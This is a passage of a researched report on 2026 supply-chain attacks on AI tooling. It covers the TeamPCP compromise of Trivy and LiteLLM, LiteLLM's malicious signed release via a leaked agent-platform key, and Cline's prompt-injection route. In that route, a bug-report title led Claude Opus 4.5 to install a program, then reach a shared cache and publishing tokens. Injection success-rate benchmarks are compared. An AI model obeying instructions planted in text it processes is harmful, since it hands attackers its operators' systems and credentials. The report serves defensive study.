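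Most of the organisations were probably exposed through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations, or 95%, had data taken before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared, although some of those organisations may have installed LiteLLM as well. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers redirected Trivy's tags. These dates contradict Hudson Rock's analysis, published by InfoStealers as *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), which attributes the whole collection to machines that ran LiteLLM.

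An organisation's presence in the files doesn't show how much it lost. SOCRadar's list includes Volkswagen with 2,242 pipeline runs but no exposed secrets. Matching a file to an organisation can also go wrong. Hudson Rock describes one file that contained a SiriusXM developer's email address but came from the systems of a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Many files contain passwords and keys but nothing to identify their owner. GitGuardian (2026) points out that nobody can warn these organisations, so they have to check their own installation records.

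AI keys were a modest part of what the attackers took. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, compared with AWS access keys from 321 and private keys from 481. According to TechRadar, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found in August that some of the stolen keys still worked, even though the organisation concerned said it had replaced them.

### What Mercor and other victims confirmed

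Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, was the first organisation to say publicly that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had acted promptly to contain the incident, and that outside specialists were investigating. The Record reports the same statement, which is not independent evidence of how many companies were affected.

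The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including source code, a user database, video interviews and passports. SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that the intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. The LiteLLM malware could have supplied that credential, but Mercor's statement did not say so or confirm what data was taken. Fortune described reports that customers' training data had leaked as unconfirmed. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites a claim that 195 terabytes were stolen in all, but the compressed archive that Hudson Rock obtained was 153 gigabytes. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) says that Meta stopped working with Mercor.

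The evidence of damage from the Trivy stage is firmer. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission AWS account, from which they took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. According to The Hacker News, the security company Checkmarx said attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to get into its GitHub repositories and publish malicious software.

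### Who was unaffected

LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its build specified the version of each dependency and so never fetched the malicious releases. The image is a standard way to run LiteLLM as a gateway, so many of the servers that held keys for several AI providers were unaffected. The attack also didn't affect the company's hosted service or people who installed LiteLLM from its GitHub code or stayed on an earlier version.

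Specifying a version number was enough to avoid these releases because the attackers had published them under new numbers. It would not have protected users of trivy-action, where the attackers changed what the existing version tags pointed to. Aqua's commercial products avoided the malicious Trivy because the company builds them on separate systems and reviews new open-source code before adding it.

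PyPI also recommends a waiting period, in which installation tools ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. This would have protected users from both LiteLLM releases. A waiting period can delay urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to let those through. It also relies on somebody else finding the malware during the wait, and in this case a bug in the malware made it easier to find. A waiting period based on the dates in Trivy's code would have failed, because the attackers had copied the old dates.

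Restricting outbound traffic could have stopped the malware from reaching its lookalike LiteLLM address. But if the Trivy malware's normal upload failed and the malware had a suitable token, it created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and put the encrypted data there. A company that allowed its pipeline to reach GitHub would have left this route open.

### LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline

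LiteLLM stopped publishing releases, replaced its credentials and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff describe a design with separate environments for security scans, publishing and two kinds of tests. A compromised scanner in such a pipeline can still read the code it scans and interfere with the results, but it can't read a publishing credential held only in another environment.

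The company has also adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's version of the short-lived credentials that GitHub jobs can use with AWS. This leaves no permanent publishing token to steal, although malicious code running in the publishing job could still use a temporary one. A project can also require a person to approve each release.

Dholakia and Jaff planned to pin other dependencies by hash, wait before upgrading them, and sign releases so users can check where they came from. Signing did not prevent a second compromise in October 2026, when LiteLLM's own pipeline published a malicious release. Separate environments also would not have protected all the stolen credentials, since the attackers had a personal GitHub token belonging to Dholakia as well as the PyPI credentials.

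### TeamPCP and the arrests in Australia

TeamPCP came to prominence in late 2025. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes the group's method as a cycle in which it puts malware into a tool that developers use, steals their credentials, and uses these to put malware into the tools those developers maintain. Between the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, the group released a self-spreading program that infected 28 JavaScript packages in under a minute, according to Trend Micro. Within days of the LiteLLM attack, malicious versions of Telnyx, a communications library, appeared on PyPI too.

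On 26 August 2026, Australian police charged two alleged TeamPCP members from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, after an investigation with the FBI that began in April. The men face 14 charges between them (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*) and appeared in a Perth court the next day (SOCRadar, 2026, *TeamPCP Arrests*). iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* reports a police estimate that repairing the damage could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

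The arrests may not end the attacks. A Google analyst told Krebs that TeamPCP was a loose community of skilled individuals rather than a structured gang. In May, somebody published the code of one of its self-spreading programs, and the group offered $1,000 to whoever used it for the largest attack. SOCRadar has also seen a broker offering the stolen data for sale on Telegram.

### A case about software rather than models

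The attackers never needed to manipulate a model, and the same method worked against Telnyx, which has nothing to do with AI models. This supports the claim that the model is often not the weakest point. Trend Micro similarly argues that an attacker has little reason to try an elaborate trick on a model when a malicious package can give them a whole cluster. But it also concludes that TeamPCP was not specifically pursuing AI companies. Before the LiteLLM attack, the group hinted on Telegram at its next target by mentioning the project's 35,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. So the case is better evidence that AI companies share the weaknesses of other software users than that attackers who want a model will choose this route.

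TeamPCP entered through credentials that Aqua had not fully revoked. The aqua-bot account exposed the most organisations, through Trivy, and LiteLLM's PyPI token extended the attack to people who had never used the scanner. The attackers took cloud keys, private keys, access tokens and AI provider keys. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependency versions, which protected its users. If LiteLLM had kept its publishing credentials out of the scanning job, a malicious scanner there could not have stolen them.

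## LiteLLM, October 2026: an unrevoked key produces a signed malicious release

After the March compromise, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline, partly so that nobody could publish with a stolen PyPI token. On 21 October 2026, the rebuilt pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. An unidentified attacker had taken control of the pipeline, starting from a key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May and failed to revoke.

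Two days later, the company published its reconstruction, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), which corrects some of its early statements. Wang wrote it with Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security. The company had first suspected that the attacker found GitHub tokens in an internal server's logs. Early summaries, such as *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) from a Korean PyTorch user forum, still give that explanation.

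### From a published key to an owner's token

On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM saved a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's deployment of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI coding agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file's history and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but they did not revoke the master key.

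Overwriting the history doesn't make a published key secret again, because someone may already have copied it and GitHub can keep the old version available to people who know its hash. Wang's own account links to the file that way. The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the platform.

The platform's agents proposed code changes as pull requests, so the platform needed a GitHub credential. LiteLLM had given it a GitHub command-line token that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. An owner can change any repository in the organisation and the rules that protect it. Nobody had narrowed the token's permissions, so the attacker now had owner-level access to every repository.

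The token also bypassed the second login factor. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but it treats a command-line token as already confirmed because its owner passed that check when creating it.

An agent that files pull requests needs to write to a branch, or side version of the code, and open a proposal. A separate machine identity with only those rights, limited to the repositories the agents worked on, would have been enough. The attacker did not need to trick an agent, because the master key gave access to the platform, where the token was stored.

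### Two more tokens and a redirected pipeline

The times below come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The last column gives the closest ATT&CK technique.

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October | Logged in to the agent platform with the master key | Valid Accounts |
| 10 October | Took the owner's GitHub token | Steal Application Access Token |
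| 10 October, 22:11 | Ran altered workflows that sent out stored secrets | Poisoned Pipeline Execution |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | Overrode the release repository's protection and changed where the pipeline got its code | Poisoned Pipeline Execution |
| 21 October, 11:39 | Published 1.107.0 on PyPI | Supply Chain Compromise |
| 21 October, 11:46 | Published the container images | Supply Chain Compromise |
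| 21 October, 11:53 | Deleted the records of the release runs | Indicator Removal |

On the evening of 10 October, the attacker added temporary branches to two repositories. The branches contained workflows (files that set out a pipeline's steps) that sent the pipelines' secrets to an outside web address. The secrets included the personal GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of both workflow runs.

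The owner's token was more powerful than the engineers' tokens combined, but using three identities let the attacker imitate ordinary teamwork, in which one person proposes a change and another approves it. Wang believes the attacker used separate tokens to avoid suspicious entries in the audit logs. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them for more credentials, mainly keys to AI providers' models.

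The release came eleven days later. An alert for deleted pipeline records, or for pipeline connections to unfamiliar addresses, could have given LiteLLM most of that time to cancel the tokens.

LiteLLM keeps its release instructions in a separate repository called project-releaser. The attacker wanted to change them to fetch LiteLLM's code from a lookalike account, Berri-AI, instead of the real one, BerriAI. Only a few people could approve changes to this repository, and the attacker couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly.

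LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". The controls were separate, but they depended on the owner's token. Suppose two controls each fail once in a hundred attacks. If the failures are independent, an attacker gets past both about once in 10,000 attacks. If one stolen token can switch off both, the chance of getting past them is at least as high as the chance that the token is stolen.

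### An approval rule for two people, satisfied by two tokens

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account to approve it. That account was locked to a physical device in the company's office, which made it hard for a remote attacker to use. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release, so that it could publish more often and add bug fixes to older versions. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

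Two-person approval is meant to stop one dishonest or careless person from publishing alone. But GitHub checks accounts, so an attacker can use a stolen token to approve as someone else. The attacker would have needed the approving account and its device under the normal rule, but the temporary rule required only the tokens of any two authorised engineers, which in a team of ten could be any of 45 pairs.

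The exception made the attack less noticeable, but the attack would probably have succeeded without it. As Wang concedes, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax the rule. That would have left another conspicuous entry in the audit log, but probably nobody would have acted on it in time. It was between 3 and 5 a.m. Pacific time, and the attacker had already overridden the release repository's protection. The release still went out about half an hour after the last of those changes.

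The second approval protects against a stolen owner's token only if it depends on something the owner can't change on GitHub. For example, the office device could add its own signature to each release, and users' software could reject any release without it. Whoever operated the device would still have to check what they were signing, and urgent fixes would have to wait for them.

### What a signature, trusted publishing and provenance prove

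LiteLLM signs its container images with cosign, an open-source tool, and in October it did so with a stored private key. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to that key signed the image and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the image is safe or that LiteLLM's staff wanted to publish it.

Trusted publishing works like the short-lived AWS tokens for GitHub jobs, with PyPI in place of AWS. PyPI issues a temporary upload token only to the repository and workflow that the project's maintainers have registered. This proves to PyPI that the upload came from the registered workflow. PyPI doesn't check who last edited the workflow or whether the workflow fetched the right code.

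Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was built, typically including the build system, the workflow and the source code version. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard for such records. Its higher levels require the build service to produce the record, so that a project's own scripts can't easily falsify it.

| Check | What it proves | What it can catch | How a release like 1.107.0 can pass |
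|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A holder of the key signed this exact file | A file altered after signing | The real pipeline signs it |
| Trusted publishing | The registered workflow uploaded the file | An upload from another repository | The attacker runs the registered workflow |
| Build provenance | The named system built the file as recorded | A file built somewhere else | The real system builds it |

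All three checks depend on LiteLLM having control of its own GitHub organisation. An intruder with an owner's rights can publish a malicious release that passes all three, even when the checks work correctly.

Provenance was the check most likely to expose this attack, because the code came from the wrong account. If the record listed every source, it would include Berri-AI, and a program that accepts only code from BerriAI would reject the release, though a person might well overlook the hyphen. But some records list only the repository whose workflow ran, here the genuine releaser, and omit code that the workflow fetched. The attacker could also have passed this check by putting the malicious code in the real repository, where somebody was more likely to see it.

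### What the repairs after March had fixed

In March, the attackers stole a PyPI token and uploaded releases without using LiteLLM's pipeline, and the repairs addressed that method. Dholakia and Jaffer wanted users to be able to verify releases even if a thief published with stolen registry credentials. When LiteLLM added SLSA provenance, it hoped users could be confident that releases were "safe and from us". The October release was unsafe even though it came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

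The repairs seem to have blocked the method they were designed to stop, which was uploading a file directly with a stolen PyPI token. The October attacker instead spent an hour redirecting the pipeline and then went through its approval step. This took longer and left more evidence, but no one used that evidence to stop the release.

The new pipeline design separated scanning, testing and publishing, but one person's token could still override the rules for all three. Other pipelines also still held valuable secrets. In March, LiteLLM had listed reducing the number of sensitive environment variables as one of its principles, yet in October its pipelines had access to two engineers' personal tokens.

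A new system can add an attack route after a clean-up, as the agent platform did. LiteLLM announced its new pipeline on 30 March and opened an early version of a managed agents platform to the public on 8 May, according to its list of posts. In the insurer's attack graph, a developer undid two well-chosen cuts by letting the build runner start training jobs. The owner's token on the agent platform had a similar effect because it linked an experimental system to every LiteLLM repository, including the one that controlled releases.

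LiteLLM made 79 security fixes in one month over the summer, including 25 to access control and 23 concerning credentials and private data, according to *August Townhall Updates* by its chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer. The company also announced a new director of security, and in September it published an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, the result of an outside audit of how well its controls worked over a period. The fixes made customers' gateways safer, but a software update can't revoke a key to the company's own agent platform. An audit can also miss such a key, since auditors usually test samples of a company's controls.

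Both compromises of LiteLLM began with an incomplete revocation. In March, Aqua had left some stolen credentials working. Two months later, LiteLLM made a similar mistake with its own key. As well as listing exposed keys, somebody therefore has to try each one after revocation and confirm that the service rejects it.

### About 49,000 downloads in under two hours

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, an hour and 44 minutes. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). That is about 470 a minute, compared with about 780 in March. The rate may be lower because more users have pinned their versions since then, but the figures come from different organisations and may not be comparable. As in March, a few busy pipelines may account for many of the downloads.

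Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM says it became aware shortly before 13:00. The container images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. A company that publishes software automatically at any hour therefore needs someone always on call who can withdraw it.

The malware had two parts, both of which ran whenever Python started on the machine (Singh, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). The first part collected credentials, including cloud keys, saved browser passwords, tokens for AI development tools and the AI provider keys in the gateway's database (Cornelißen, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, 2026). On cloud machines, it also requested the credentials of the machine's role from the metadata service.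 The second part checked a file on GitHub every hour for a server address and ran whatever code that server supplied (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). To clean up, users had to delete the malicious files and then replace every secret the machine could reach, because installing an older version over the malicious one was not enough.

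Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. PyPI had blocked the release nearly three hours earlier, but that could not protect people who had already installed it. Wiz connected the testing with LLMjacking, in which criminals run models on other people's cloud accounts. Martin reported on 26 October that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

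The March attack did not affect users of the official container image, because its build pinned each dependency. In October, the pipeline put the malicious code into the image itself, which exposed some of those users. Three general tags, including "latest", also pointed to malicious images, so a server could receive one without anybody choosing version 1.107.0. Users who stayed on an earlier version were safe, as were enterprise customers on LiteLLM's private release. Anyone who waited three days before installing new releases would have avoided this one, because LiteLLM and PyPI withdrew it within three hours.

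### What LiteLLM has changed

LiteLLM immediately locked its public registries, removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was sure of, and began revoking every token in its internal systems and at its suppliers. An owner's token had been stolen, so it could not quickly tell which other accounts were safe.

In *What we are changing after October 21*, published on 30 October, LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had built, signed and published the malware, and addressed why the March repairs had not prevented this. The table compares the company's main changes since the October attack with the route the attack took.

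| Change | Date | What it cuts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke every token | From 21 October | Further use of the stolen tokens | A key that somebody later leaks and forgets |
| Replace the image signing key | 23 October | Forged images, if the attacker copied the old key | Images that the pipeline itself signs |
| Change the release schedule and try out a long-term version | 2 November | Perhaps the pressure to relax the approval rule | An owner's power to relax it |
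| Send the most serious fixes to a private registry first | 12 November | Attacks that use a public fix as a guide | The October route |
| Sign without a stored key | 15 November | Theft of a signing key | Signatures made by a redirected pipeline |
| Fix flaws found by the security company Trail of Bits | From 23 November | Attacks through those flaws | The October route, which needed no flaw in LiteLLM's software |

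When LiteLLM replaced its signing key after the break-in, users who saw the new public key on 23 October had to decide whether LiteLLM or an intruder had put it there. GitHub did not show the change as verified until a week later, when LiteLLM also published the new key's fingerprint, a short value that users can check against their copy of the key.

Signing without a stored key uses the same kind of GitHub statement as trusted publishing. The release job creates a temporary key and presents GitHub's statement to an outside certificate service, which issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to the workflow. The job signs the image and discards the key, so a thief can't copy it later. The signing tool normally also records each signature in a public log, which LiteLLM could check for unexpected ones.

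LiteLLM's December release notes, copied in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), explain how to check the new signatures. Users confirm that the signature came from the release workflow on the main branch of project-releaser, the repository the attacker altered in October. This protects users against a stolen key but not against a repeat of the October attack, because malicious images would pass the check if an intruder gained control of that branch again.

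A narrower token on the agent platform would have blocked more of the attack, but perhaps not all of it. If the token had only been able to write to branches and open pull requests, the attacker could not have overridden the protection on project-releaser. But someone who can write to a branch may be able to alter a script that the pipeline runs and steal the secrets available to it. At LiteLLM those secrets included two engineers' tokens, and that week two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker would still have needed to get malicious code into the release, but might have used the two maintainers' accounts to propose and approve it in what looked like the normal way. LiteLLM therefore needed to keep personal tokens out of its pipelines as well as limit the agents' token.

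The case supports the claim that the model is often not the weakest point. The agent platform would have been just as dangerous if an ordinary script had filed the pull requests, and revoking one key would have stopped the attack at the start. The case is also better evidence of what attackers want than the March case, because the attacker searched LiteLLM's systems mainly for keys to AI models, and somebody soon tested the stolen AWS accounts for access to AI models too.

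The attacker entered with the master key that LiteLLM had published in May. The organisation owner's token expanded the attacker's access the most, because it gave control of every repository and of the rules that protected the release. The attacker took GitHub tokens and other internal credentials from LiteLLM, and cloud credentials from people who installed the release. The restricted approvals on project-releaser stayed in force until the attacker used the owner's token to override them. Revoking the key in May would have prevented this means of entry before anyone used it.

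## Cline, February 2026: a model inside the build pipeline becomes the way in

LiteLLM's attacker took a powerful token from an agent platform without tricking an agent. Eight months earlier, an attacker could get into the build pipeline of Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding assistant, just by tricking an agent. Cline used a model to sort bug reports from the public. The model could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could get it to run commands of their choice by writing a bug report. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a credential exposed by this flaw to publish an unauthorised release of Cline.

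The security researcher who found the flaw, Adnan Khan, describes it in *Clinejection*, and Cline's *Post-mortem* confirms his account of the route.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it has to work on as one sequence of text. Developers train it to follow the instructions and only read the material, but nothing in the software enforces the difference. Databases once had a similar weakness, because visitors to a website could type database commands into its forms. Programmers largely solved that by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but a language model has no separate channel for the material it reads.

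In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model. In an indirect one, they plant it in something the model will read while working for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or a bug report. The harm depends on what the model can do. If a bug report tells a chatbot to install a program, the worst result may be a strange summary, but an agent with a command line can install it.

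### From a bug report to the publishing credentials

Cline's sorting job ran whenever somebody opened a bug report. It copied the report's title into the instructions for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, which could edit files and run any command on the runner. The job's GitHub token could read the code and edit bug reports, but not change the code. The job's only other secret was a key for Anthropic's models.

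Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository, using his own key. His title told the model to install a helper program before continuing, and the model did so in every attempt. The program ran during the installation, so the model could not inspect it first.

The next step used the build cache, a store of files that jobs would otherwise have to download or build again. On GitHub, jobs that ran on a repository's main branch shared a cache, and any of them could write to it, even if its instructions never mentioned caching. Cline's sorting job shared this cache with the job that published a nightly test version of the software. Khan had already described attackers moving between jobs this way in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024).

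A job can't overwrite a saved cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache grows beyond 10 GB. An intruder in the sorting job could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real entries, then save altered files under the same names. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted entries only once a day, which made the attack much harder.

The nightly job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code. It held tokens for two stores of editor extensions and for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software. Cline used these tokens for test versions, but the extension stores tie a token to a publisher, not to one extension, and Cline's test and production versions shared an npm package. So each token could also publish a production release, without the approval that Cline normally required. The full route was:

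- stranger → sorting job → shared cache → nightly release job → publishing tokens

This is the link from a stranger to the build runner that prompt injection added to the insurer's attack graph. A review of the sorting job's own token would not have revealed the danger, because the attack route didn't use that token.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the sorting job |
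| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January–7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January–3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in ways that suggest a tampered cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the sorting job within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan they have working Cline credentials |
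| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Somebody publishes Cline 2.3.0 on npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |

Cline had replaced the tokens for the extension stores, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked npm's management page and saw no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works after revoking it, which would also have caught LiteLLM's forgotten master key.

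Cline probably no longer needed the exposed token. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from npm's records that Cline had already set up trusted publishing but had not disabled publishing with long-lived tokens. The unauthorised release stood out because it came from an ordinary account and had no signed record of how it was built. The security company StepSecurity flagged it after 14 minutes, as Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. But it was 3:26 a.m. in California, and the release stayed up for about eight hours.

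### About 4,000 downloads and an unwanted agent

Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads of the release, which differed from the previous version only in its version number and one added instruction that installed the open-source agent OpenClaw. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected, and Cline says nobody accessed users' data.

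Researchers disagree about how dangerous this was. Likhith argues that OpenClaw gives an attacker a lasting foothold, because its background service can run commands and survives restarts. Plate replies that the release neither installed nor started that service, and thinks the attack looks more like a prank. Plate's view fits the added instruction better. Likhith also cites a serious OpenClaw flaw, but it affected only versions before 2026.1.29, and the release fetched the newest version. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity low. The thief could have done far worse with the same token, as TeamPCP showed a month later when it used LiteLLM's token to publish malware.

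The thief's identity is unknown. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* claims that the thief found Khan's demonstration in his test repository. Khan writes that it is unclear whether the cache tampering began with the sorting job, although he calls that the most obvious path. Cline treats the flaw as the cause but describes only what an attacker could have done, and neither Khan nor Cline identifies the bug report that carried the instruction. It is certain that the route existed and that somebody misused the npm token, but only probable that the thief got the token by prompt injection.

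### The model's part and the infrastructure's part

| Weakness | Where it lay | What would have removed it | What an attacker could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model followed an instruction in a title | Model | Reliable refusal | Reach the cache through any other job that ran strangers' code |
| A stranger could start a job with a command line | Permissions | Let the model only read reports and suggest labels | Get reports mislabelled |
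| The sorting and release jobs shared a cache | Pipeline | Build releases without a cache | Steal the key for Anthropic's models |
| Tokens for test versions could publish production releases | Credentials | Use a separate publisher and package for test versions | Publish malicious test versions |
| The exposed npm token kept working | Credentials | Revoke it and test it | Use it before the revocation |

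Removing any one of the first three weaknesses would have blocked this route. The attack would have stopped at the first step if the model had refused the instruction or the sorting job had lacked a command line. If Cline had separated the cache, the attacker could still have run code in the sorting job but would not have reached the publishing tokens.

Fixing the model would have left the rest of the route open to other attacks. In May 2026, an attacker compromised TanStack, a collection of open-source web development tools, through a shared cache, with no model involved. According to *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026), one of TanStack's jobs automatically ran a stranger's proposed code, which altered the cache. The release job then loaded the altered files, which stole its short-lived token and published malware with a valid provenance record. Trusted publishing would therefore not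 have protected Cline if its release job had kept using the shared cache. Cline has removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials.

GitHub has since closed much of this route for all its users. Jobs that outsiders can trigger now get read-only access to the main branch's cache, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), but jobs that start when a collaborator changes the code can still write to it. In November, Worty and Madder's *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) described a similar route from a model that labelled bug reports to the publishing pipeline of OpenAI's coding agent.

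An assistant without a command line can still leak secrets if it can read them and post in public. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a bug report in a public repository could make GitHub's own AI agent reveal the contents of the same organisation's private repositories. Cline says any future automation will be read-only and have no command line, but Cline would also need to limit what the assistant can read.

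By the test this account uses for every case, Cline is evidence against the claim that the model is often not the weakest point, because a simple program that sorted reports by keyword would not have run a stranger's command. The case also partly supports the claim, since tricking the model would have achieved little without the command line, the shared cache and the powerful tokens.

### Train the model or limit its permissions

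Some developers hope that training will make prompt injection rare enough to manage. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resistance to prompt injection. Others argue that no training will stop every attack, so companies should assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and should restrict what it can do. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

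Measurements support parts of both positions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its reply hid this from the user. The other nine checked only the action or only the reply. The table adds results for newer models, as reported by The Decoder, VentureBeat and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

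| Model | Test | Attackers' success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public contest, per attempt | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public contest, per attempt | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
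| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions planted in material the agent reads | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts. Even for a single model, Opus 4.6, the results depended heavily on the setting. Safeguards around the model helped, but attackers using the graphical interface still succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt.

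Opus 4.5, the model in Cline's sorting job, was the hardest to trick in the contest, yet it followed Khan's instruction every time. This may be partly because installing a tool looks like a normal step in software work, whereas the contest asked for actions that were clearly harmful to the user. The contest's rate is also an average that includes many failed ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. Cline's job was public, so an attacker could copy it, try different titles in private and send only one that worked. The contest's low average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a rehearsed attack.

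An attacker can also try many targets. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub mentioned Anthropic's coding action, the component that Cline used. Not all of these are open to strangers. But if an attacker tried 1,000 projects that were, and succeeded at the 2% rate recorded for Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, they would get into about 20.

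Isbarov and colleagues also tested both kinds of defence in live pipelines. Six of the nine models refused every instruction planted in a bug report or in the description of a proposed code change. But seven of the nine followed instructions in a configuration file, which coding agents treat as guidance from the project's owner. A stranger can add such a file to a proposed change, and the agent may load it before anyone has approved the change. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both methods, so training can help against planted configuration files too. However, the researchers ran each attack only five times, and five failed attacks are consistent with a success rate as high as 43%.

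Changes to the pipeline also helped, but some of them broke legitimate tasks. Without defences, all nine attacks on the review of proposed changes worked. Keeping the GitHub token off the runner's disk reduced this to six and didn't interfere with any of the five legitimate tasks. When the researchers also restricted the agent's tools and removed all Markdown files, because the configuration files they tested were in that format, two attacks still worked and one legitimate task failed. Allowing only trusted authors to start the agent stopped the last two attacks but made a second legitimate task fail, and it would be unworkable for an assistant meant to sort reports from the public.

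One of the two remaining attacks persuaded the agent to approve bad code, and the other ran up the owner's bill. Limits on tools can't prevent a bad approval, because the agent only has to leave a problem out of its review. Better training matters most against bad approvals, along with a person who checks the agent's approval before anyone merges the code.

For a job like Cline's, though, limiting permissions is the stronger defence. The attacker needed to succeed only once, could rehearse for free, and could gain control of software with millions of installations. If the sorting job had had no command line, an attacker could not have used it to reach the cache, however persuasive the bug report. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, similarly call for defences in the system around the model as well as in its training. Gray Swan has repeated the contest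 throughout 2026, and AI companies are sponsoring a further bounty for attacks on agents in real products, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

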